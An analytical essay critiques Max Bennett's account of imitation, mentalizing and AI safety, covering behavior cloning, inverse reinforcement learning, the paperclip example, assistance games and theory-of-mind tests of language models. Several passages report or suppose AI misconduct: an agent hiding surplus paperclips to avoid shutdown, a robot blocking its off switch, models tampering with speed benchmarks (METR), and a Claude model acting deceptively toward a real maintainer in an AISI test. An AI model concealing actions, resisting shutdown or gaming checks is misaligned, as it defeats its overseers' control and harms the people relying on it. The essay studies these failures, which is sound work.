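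Animals other than primates also learn techniques by watching. In *Five Breakthroughs* Bennett acknowledges that reptiles and rats imitate movements, and explains this as a complex reflex. In the reptile study, by Anna Kis and colleagues, bearded dragons watched another lizard slide open a wire door with its head to reach food. The watchers opened the door the same way, while lizards that had seen the door move by itself did not. "Reflex" seems a poor description of opening a door to get food.

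### Neurons that respond to doing and seeing

Bennett's evidence from the brain includes mirror neurons, which Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues discovered in macaques in the early 1990s. These cells fire both when a monkey performs an action, such as grasping food, and when it sees someone else perform it. Some fire even when a screen hides the end of the movement.

In 2005 Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues recorded mirror neurons in the parietal lobe while a monkey picked up food either to eat it or to put it in a container. Many cells fired differently during the grasp depending on what came next, and often showed the same difference when the monkey watched an experimenter. Since the grasps were alike, Bennett takes this as evidence that mirror neurons represent the goal of an action. But the container was in view only when the experimenter was going to use it, so the cells could have been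 responding to a visible cue about the next movement.

Gregory Hickok set out a broader challenge in *Eight problems for the mirror neuron theory of action understanding in monkeys and humans* (2009). Nobody had shown that monkeys lose their understanding of actions when their mirror neurons stop working. Some people with brain damage can no longer perform certain actions but still recognize them, so understanding an action does not seem to depend on being able to perform it. Hickok proposes instead that the cells help an animal select a response by linking what it sees to what it might do. Macaques also have mirror neurons but rarely imitate new skills, so the cells can't be sufficient for imitation. Bennett cites Hickok as evidence that the matter is controversial but doesn't answer his objections.

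Bennett also wrote in 2021 that he was not aware of reports of mirror neurons in non-primate mammals. Two years later, Taehong Yang and colleagues described cells in the mouse hypothalamus that are active both when a male fights and when he watches other males fight. Silencing the cells reduced fighting, and activating them made mice behave aggressively even toward their own reflections. An earlier hint appears in *Five Breakthroughs* itself, which mentions rat neurons that respond both to the rat's own pain and to another's.

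These findings rule out the simple argument that only primates have mirroring cells. They also show that a brain can use the same cells to represent its own behavior and another animal's, without any of the newer cortex Bennett's account depends on. But they don't refute his narrower claim that other mammals lack mirror neurons selective for goals, because the mouse cells are involved in fighting and lie in an ancient region that has nothing to do with tool use.

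### When small copying errors add up

In machine learning, the simplest form of imitation is direct copying, or behavior cloning. The system receives situations paired with the demonstrator's responses and learns to predict the response from the situation. Bennett's example in *A Brief History of Intelligence* is ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, ALVINN used a three-layer network that took in a 30-by-32-pixel image and produced a steering command. Training took about five minutes for each type of road.

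A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a system that has only watched good driving has few examples of how to get back there. One small error can take it into an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose the copier makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step while it is in familiar situations, and a run lasts *T* steps. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to mistakes at every later step, so the expected number of mistakes per run can grow in proportion to *eT*². With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, roughly one run in ten contains a mistake, and on average about half the run remains when the first one happens. The expected number is therefore around 5, about half of *eT*² = 10.

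In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner takes control, the demonstrator states what he would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the system retrains on all the examples collected so far. After several rounds, the learner has learned how to respond in the situations that its own mistakes produce. The total error then grows only in proportion to *eT*, which is 0.1 in the example, provided that the learner can easily recover from a single mistake, which it can't if one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff. In a racing video game, their system stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while one that learned only from the human player's laps kept falling off.

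DAgger still copies responses without inferring goals, but it does so in more useful situations. The failure of simple copying is therefore a weaker argument for Bennett than it first appears, because compounding errors are a sign that the examples are incomplete, and a teacher can supply the missing ones. The teacher may not always need to supply more, since Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that direct copying can avoid the penalty for long runs under certain conditions.

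A young chimpanzee learning to crack nuts has no teacher to label each move, but it already wants the nut and finds out whether it opens. It can therefore practice by trial and error without inferring what its mother intended.

### What the helicopter learned from its pilots

Course notes from Stanford University distinguish direct copying from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward, a score for how good each outcome is, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. An inverse reinforcement learning system instead infers a reward that would explain the behavior it observes, and can then look for its own way to earn that reward.

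Bennett's main example is the helicopter that Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng taught to perform aerobatics. An expert flew each maneuver several times by remote control, never perfectly and with different timing each time. The researchers' algorithm lined the flights up in time and treated each as an imperfect version of one hidden path that the pilot intended. It estimated that path, along with a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. The system then computed controls to maximize the total reward, which was higher the closer the helicopter stayed to the path.

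*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the researchers' paper, reports that the helicopter eventually outperformed its human teacher. Bennett's example is fair because the system estimated something the pilot was trying to do and used that estimate to improve on his flying. But the goal it inferred was only a flight path and didn't include any reason for flying it.

According to the commentary, the helicopter system also succeeded because it had information about how the vehicle worked, as well as about the pilot's goal. Earlier systems that copied the pilots of small planes had no information about either, and they failed when a disturbance put the aircraft into an unfamiliar state. The helicopter system's engineers had fixed the structure of its flight model in advance, using general knowledge of helicopters. The result therefore can't show how much of the improvement came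 from inferring the goal, just as the transparent box left it unclear whether chimpanzees were inferring intentions or working out how the box worked.

Doing better than the demonstrator doesn't prove that a learner inferred the goal, either. Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chess model trained only to predict the moves of players rated up to 1,000 could play at a rating of about 1,500 when they made it favor its most probable moves. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often better than the move any one of them would make.

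### One behavior, many possible goals

A basic difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning is that many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because a person who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. Researchers can exclude these answers by assuming that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally. But people make systematic mistakes, and a learner built on that assumption will treat those mistakes as evidence of what people want.

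In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to infer a person's goals and mistakes together. They describe a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, the process that turns the reward into behavior, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behavior, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

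Imagine a pilot who always drifts left during a roll. A sensible observer would say that he wants a straight roll and has a bad habit. Three other descriptions predict exactly the same flight:

- He is perfectly rational and wants to do precisely what he does, drift included.
- He is perfectly irrational, wants the opposite of everything he does, and always gets it wrong.
- He wants nothing, and simply has a fixed habit of flying this way.

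Armstrong and Mindermann showed that descriptions like these are about as simple as any that fit the behavior, so simplicity gives no reason to choose the sensible one. Watching more flights doesn't help, since every description predicts those too. The observer needs an assumption about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, and can't get it from behavior alone.

The helicopter's engineers made such an assumption when they treated differences between flights as errors around a single intended path. This worked because the pilot's errors varied. If the pilot had drifted left on every flight, the system would have learned the drift as part of the path, unless the engineers had told it what a proper roll looks like. A primate might solve the same problem by assuming that others want what it would want in their place. Bennett says the learner should infer the goal, but this leaves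 out a large part of the job, which is first deciding what to assume about the demonstrator.

### Copying on a large scale

Recent robots are strong evidence against Bennett's claim, because engineers have trained them largely by direct copying. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controls robot arms on a mobile base. It learned from about 400 hours of demonstrations by such robots, plus data from other robots and the web, and it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered. In November 2025 Generalist AI reported training its model GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, and found that performance improved predictably with more data. Neither company had its model infer a reward from the demonstrations.

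Goals still played a part. People gave π0.5 instructions in words, and it had learned from examples labeled with steps such as picking up a plate, so it didn't have to work out the purpose of an arm's movements from the movements alone. People also choose which demonstrations to keep. When engineers discard the failures, they give the system information about the goal without writing it down.

Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence went beyond copying with π*0.6, a model that also learned from its own attempts, from people who took over when it went wrong, and from labels that marked success or failure. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The company had run into the same problem as Pomerleau and addressed it by combining corrections like those in DAgger with ordinary reinforcement learning. People again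 supplied the goal by telling the robot when it had succeeded.

The amount of data needed still somewhat supports Bennett's view. A chimpanzee can learn from a handful of demonstrations, while AI systems may need hundreds of hours because they don't know what a demonstration is for. But the chimpanzee has also practiced using its body for years and already knows a good deal about objects, so its speed doesn't show that it reads minds.

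The case for implicit inference is better for language models. Their first stage of training is direct copying on an enormous scale, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text that a person wrote. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a system can do this well only by inferring something about the writer, including what the writer believes and wants. A letter of complaint continues differently from a letter of thanks, so a model that distinguishes the two will predict better. Nobody has to build in a separate step for inferring the goal, because training reinforces whatever improves prediction.

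An early experiment on code supports Andreas but also exposes a gap in Bennett's claim. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, a model trained on public code, by giving it examples to continue. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples. It had apparently inferred what sort of programmer it was imitating. A programmer who writes bugs is still trying to write code that works, and a learner of the kind Bennett describes would have trained itself toward that aim, whereas Codex used what it had inferred to reproduce the mistakes.

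## The paperclip example and whether understanding people is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a paperclip-making superintelligence in a 2003 paper and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the book, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, adds an intermediate step in which the machine works out that it would get more clips if it were smarter and starts improving its own algorithm. Setting a limit may not help. Bostrom points out that a machine told to make exactly a million clips could never be completely certain that it had, and might use up vast resources recounting them.

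Bennett takes up the example in the chapter of *A Brief History of Intelligence* about ChatGPT. *What Brains of the Past Teach Us About the AI of the Future*, a magazine summary of the book, describes someone asking an AI to run a paperclip factory as efficiently as possible. The AI follows the request literally, with the same result as in Bostrom's version, because it fails to infer the intent behind it. Bennett told the story again in 2024 on Lux Capital's podcast *The Orthogonal Bet* to show how imprecise language is. He said that speakers leave out most of what they mean and listeners infer the rest without noticing.

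Bennett's retelling changes the problem. The final goal of Bostrom's machine is to make paperclips, whereas Bennett's machine is "entirely benign" but misunderstands an instruction. Understanding people better will prevent the disaster if an AI's goal is to do what they ask, but not if its goal is to make paperclips.

Bennett writes that without "a reliable understanding of how the human mind works," AI systems will always risk turning a harmless request into a catastrophe. He never says that such an understanding would be enough, but a reader could easily conclude that it would, because he puts the passage under the heading "The secret to AI safety lives in monkey brains" and explains the disaster entirely by the failure to infer intent. Even the claim that this understanding is necessary is too broad, since a machine that can only stamp out 1,000 clips a week doesn't need a model of anyone's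 mind to be safe. The claim is much more plausible for systems that take open-ended instructions and have many ways of carrying them out.

### The machine that knows what was meant

Bostrom anticipated the reply that such a clever machine would know better. In one of his examples, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to put electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. He grants that the AI may understand that nobody meant this, but says it would care about what they meant only as a means to its own goal. It might, for example, pretend to share their wishes until it was too powerful to stop. The CSER article instead describes the danger as an agent that "lacks common sense," which is closer to Bennett's reading than to Bostrom's passage.

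Rob Bensinger developed the objection in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He accepts that a superintelligence could work out what its makers value. But it would act on that knowledge only if its existing goal required it to, and its makers have to supply that goal early on, when they understand their own values poorly. The system would keep pursuing this flawed goal even after it understood their values better than they do. Telling it to do what they mean doesn't avoid the problem, because they would first have to build a system whose goal is to follow that instruction.

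### One order and three agents

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI that runs a small factory to make as many paperclips as it can. She means a week's stock, about 1,000.

An agent with no model of the speaker has only her words to go on. Asked to make paperclips, it makes them until the wire runs out and then looks for more wire. OpenAI reported a harmless failure of this kind in 2016, when it trained a system to play a boat-racing game using the game's score as the reward. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Bennett's diagnosis fits this system well, because it had no representation of what a race was for.

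An agent could be 98% sure she means a week's stock but still be rewarded with one point per clip. It would earn 1,000 points for stopping at 1,000 clips and a million for making a million. Being 98% sure of what she meant doesn't change this comparison, because the reward depends only on the number of clips.

The agent can still use its understanding to predict what she will do. Suppose there is a 98% chance that she will notice the extra boxes and switch it off at 2,000 clips. Overproducing openly then earns an average of 0.98 × 2,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 21,960 points. If the agent can hide the boxes, it earns the full million. Knowing what she wants has made it more dangerous because it knows what to conceal. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking makes a similar point about a robot sent to fetch coffee. When the person realizes the order has gone wrong and reaches for the off button,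 the robot, though it has no will to live, blocks her because it can't get the coffee once it is off.

A third agent aims to give the speaker what she wants, but is unsure what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes this arrangement, which researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot share one reward, which only the person knows, and the robot treats what she says and does as evidence about it. A robot that watches someone get coffee should learn to bring her coffee. If it simply adopted the goal that inverse reinforcement learning infers from her behavior, it would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that the person may do better by choosing actions that teach the robot what she wants than by performing the task as well as she can.

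The table gives invented values, measured by how good each outcome is for the shop owner. Asking her costs 0.1.

| What the agent does | Value if she wants a week's stock (98%) | Value if she wants as many as possible (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 1,000 and stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes a million | −100 | 100 | −96 |
| Asks, then does what she says | 0.9 | 99.9 | 2.88 |

The agent asks, because a question takes little effort and either mistake could be serious. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same four researchers showed that this kind of uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off, since it can learn something about what she wants from her decision.

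This agent fails when it misreads the speaker badly enough. With the values in the table, it makes a million clips without asking once it puts the chance that she wants a week's stock below about one in a thousand. If it starts with that chance at zero, nothing she says can raise it, because updating on evidence never raises a probability of zero. The agent would have to explain her protests as some kind of mistake. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot in an assistance game can ignore an order to shut down if its designers gave it wrong assumptions about the reward. Bennett is therefore correct that an agent with the right goal still needs to understand people.

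Nobody knows how to give a real system that goal reliably. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had made the job easier than people like Bensinger expected. Developers no longer have to code human values before a system understands anything. They first train a model on human writing, which teaches it a great deal about what people want, and then train it to act on that. This is probably the best case for making understanding central to AI safety, as Bennett does. But the later training rewards behavior that people approve of, and a system can earn approval by aiming at approval itself, which its understanding of people would also help it do.

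### Similar brains and similar rewards

Bennett made another argument about AI and intent at the end of his account of mentalizing on The Cognitive Revolution. People read each other by projection: they imagine themselves in another person's place and assume that person feels what they would feel. This works fairly well because human brains run on similar mechanisms and find similar things rewarding. It goes wrong when people differ, as when someone wrongly assumes a friend shares their preference. An AI with a "woefully" different brain couldn't rely on projection, so it might need very different ways of grasping what people mean.

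This fits with his view that primates understand others through a model of themselves. But his argument covers only how similar rewards help one person guess what another wants. Similar rewards also give people some common interests, along with feelings such as sympathy and guilt, which make them more likely to use that guess kindly. Understanding someone doesn't guarantee kindness, since a swindler can imagine himself in his victim's position very accurately.

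Bennett's own primate examples support the same point. Belle and Rock, the chimpanzees who kept outwitting each other over hidden food, each used what they understood about the other to get more of it. In the magazine summary, he describes mentalizing as a product of a "political arms race" among early primates. If he is right, natural selection favored mentalizing partly because it helped animals outmaneuver rivals, which is a reason to doubt that studying primate brains will show us how to make AI safe.

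Bennett also places the source of goals in the amygdala, outside the newer primate areas. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the whole brain in a similar way. In his view, a learning subsystem, made up mainly of structures such as the neocortex and hippocampus, can learn almost anything, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and rewards that shape what it learns. (Bennett calls his first breakthrough "steering" too, but he means something different.) All the areas Bennett wants engineers to learn from belong to the learning subsystem. Copying them might produce a system that understands people, but its goals would have to come from elsewhere.

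In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Emmett Shear, the founder of the AI company Softmax, argues that AI systems will need both a strong theory of mind and a capacity for genuine care. He also thinks that following instructions faithfully becomes dangerous as systems grow more powerful, because some of the people giving the instructions will have bad intentions. An AI that did exactly what such a person meant would avoid the misunderstanding in Bennett's paperclip example but still do harm.

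### What language models infer about people

In late 2023, Bennett discussed reports that OpenAI was giving its models a way to search through possible answers before replying. He told The Creative Process' *Evolution, AI and the Five Breakthroughs That Made Our Brains* that such a model still wouldn't have human-like intelligence, partly because it would lack mentalizing. He was less definite in the Lux Capital interview. He said that a child has only a few years to learn to deal with other people, so it needs brain machinery suited to this, whereas a language model can train on "millions and millions of theory of mind word problems" until its performance is hard to tell from a person's. He expected this approach to fail in unfamiliar situations, and worried about putting such a model into a robot that helps elderly people at home.

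The early tests gave mixed results. Michal Kosinski gave models 40 written false-belief tasks, counting a task as solved only if the model got all eight versions right. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate." When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that a person looking at it would expect chocolate. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but poorly on recognizing faux pas. It did much better on faux pas when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely, so it had apparently made the inference before but not committed to an answer.

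In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters believe. They gave it short stories in which two characters each change the contents of a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They then altered the model's internal activity and used the changes in its answers to work out the steps it follows. The model tags each character, object and state by its order in the story. When asked what a character believes, it uses these tags to look up the matching state. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, a further tag links them, and the model updates the observer's beliefs to include what the other character did.

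So the model's answers come from more than memorized phrases. But its procedure is much closer to a record of who saw what than to Bennett's self-model, and it doesn't require the model to imagine itself in the character's place. The same kind of record could explain many of the results with apes and monkeys, so the model's success makes that simpler explanation a little more credible.

Other researchers have tested whether models use the mental states they infer. Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote simple stories for *SimpleToM* (2024), such as one in which a shopper picks up a can of chips without knowing that the chips are moldy. GPT-4o correctly identified what the character knew more than 95% of the time, but it predicted the character's next action correctly only about half the time. It might, for example, expect the shopper to report the mold. It correctly judged whether the character's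 action was reasonable about 15% of the time. Reminding it of its answer about what the character knew improved its predictions considerably. In 2025, Matthew Riemer and colleagues described a similar gap in simple repeated games, where models could predict a partner's moves but often failed to adjust their own.

The closest test of Bennett's 2023 prediction is a 2025 study by Jared Moore and colleagues of o1-preview, one of the first OpenAI models to reason at length before answering. Players had to persuade someone to choose a particular option, which required finding out what that person already knew and wanted. People succeeded 11 percentage points more often than the model. When the model was given the person's preferences at the start, it did better than people. It planned well but didn't find out enough about the other person, which an agent in an assistance game needs to do. Models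 have become far more capable since o1-preview came out in 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the result is still useful because it separates planning from finding out what someone wants.

Language models have acquired a good deal of theory of mind without a granular prefrontal cortex, a body or a childhood. This gives some support to critics who doubted that AI would need to resemble the brain. *Looking for Rosie*, Bernstein's (2024) review of Bennett's book, compares brain-inspired AI to early attempts to fly by copying birds, since modern aircraft fly very differently. Bennett himself told Lux Capital that AI doesn't need to be biologically inspired, but he defended brain-inspired research as insurance in case scaling up existing models stopped working.

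This doesn't refute his account of primate evolution, because an ability can be built in more than one way, as he argues about birds. The magazine summary makes a stronger claim, that the new primate areas contain "the algorithmic blueprint" for AI that infers what people want. Engineers have made a lot of progress toward such AI without that blueprint. The best remaining argument for it is that people apply their understanding of others automatically, while GPT-4o often needed a reminder.

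### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Some real systems now behave like the per-clip agent. In 2025, the evaluation organization METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models were cheating on programming and research tasks. Asked to make a program run faster, for example, a model might tamper with the code that measured the program's speed. Unlike the agent steering the boat in the racing game, which had no way of knowing what the game's designers intended, these models could describe what their users wanted. They rejected such shortcuts when asked about them, but took them anyway. METR concluded that the cheating did not come from a failure to understand the user.

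A more serious case followed in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully and deceptively toward a real software project and its maintainer during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute reported no resulting harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute describes replaying the scenario. When asked separately, the model often judged that an attack would be harmful, but telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. In its own assessment, published the same month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

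The replays don't show why the model's judgment made so little difference. The model may not have applied that judgment during the task, much as GPT-4o failed to use what it knew about the shopper. It may have applied it but given the task more weight, or it may not have believed that the person was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement could come from suspicion. The finding also concerns whether a model recognizes harm, which isn't quite the same as understanding what its testers want. If the model failed to apply what it knew, training it to do so might help, which would be close to what Bennett recommends. If it gave the task more weight than the harm, a better understanding of people wouldn't change that preference.
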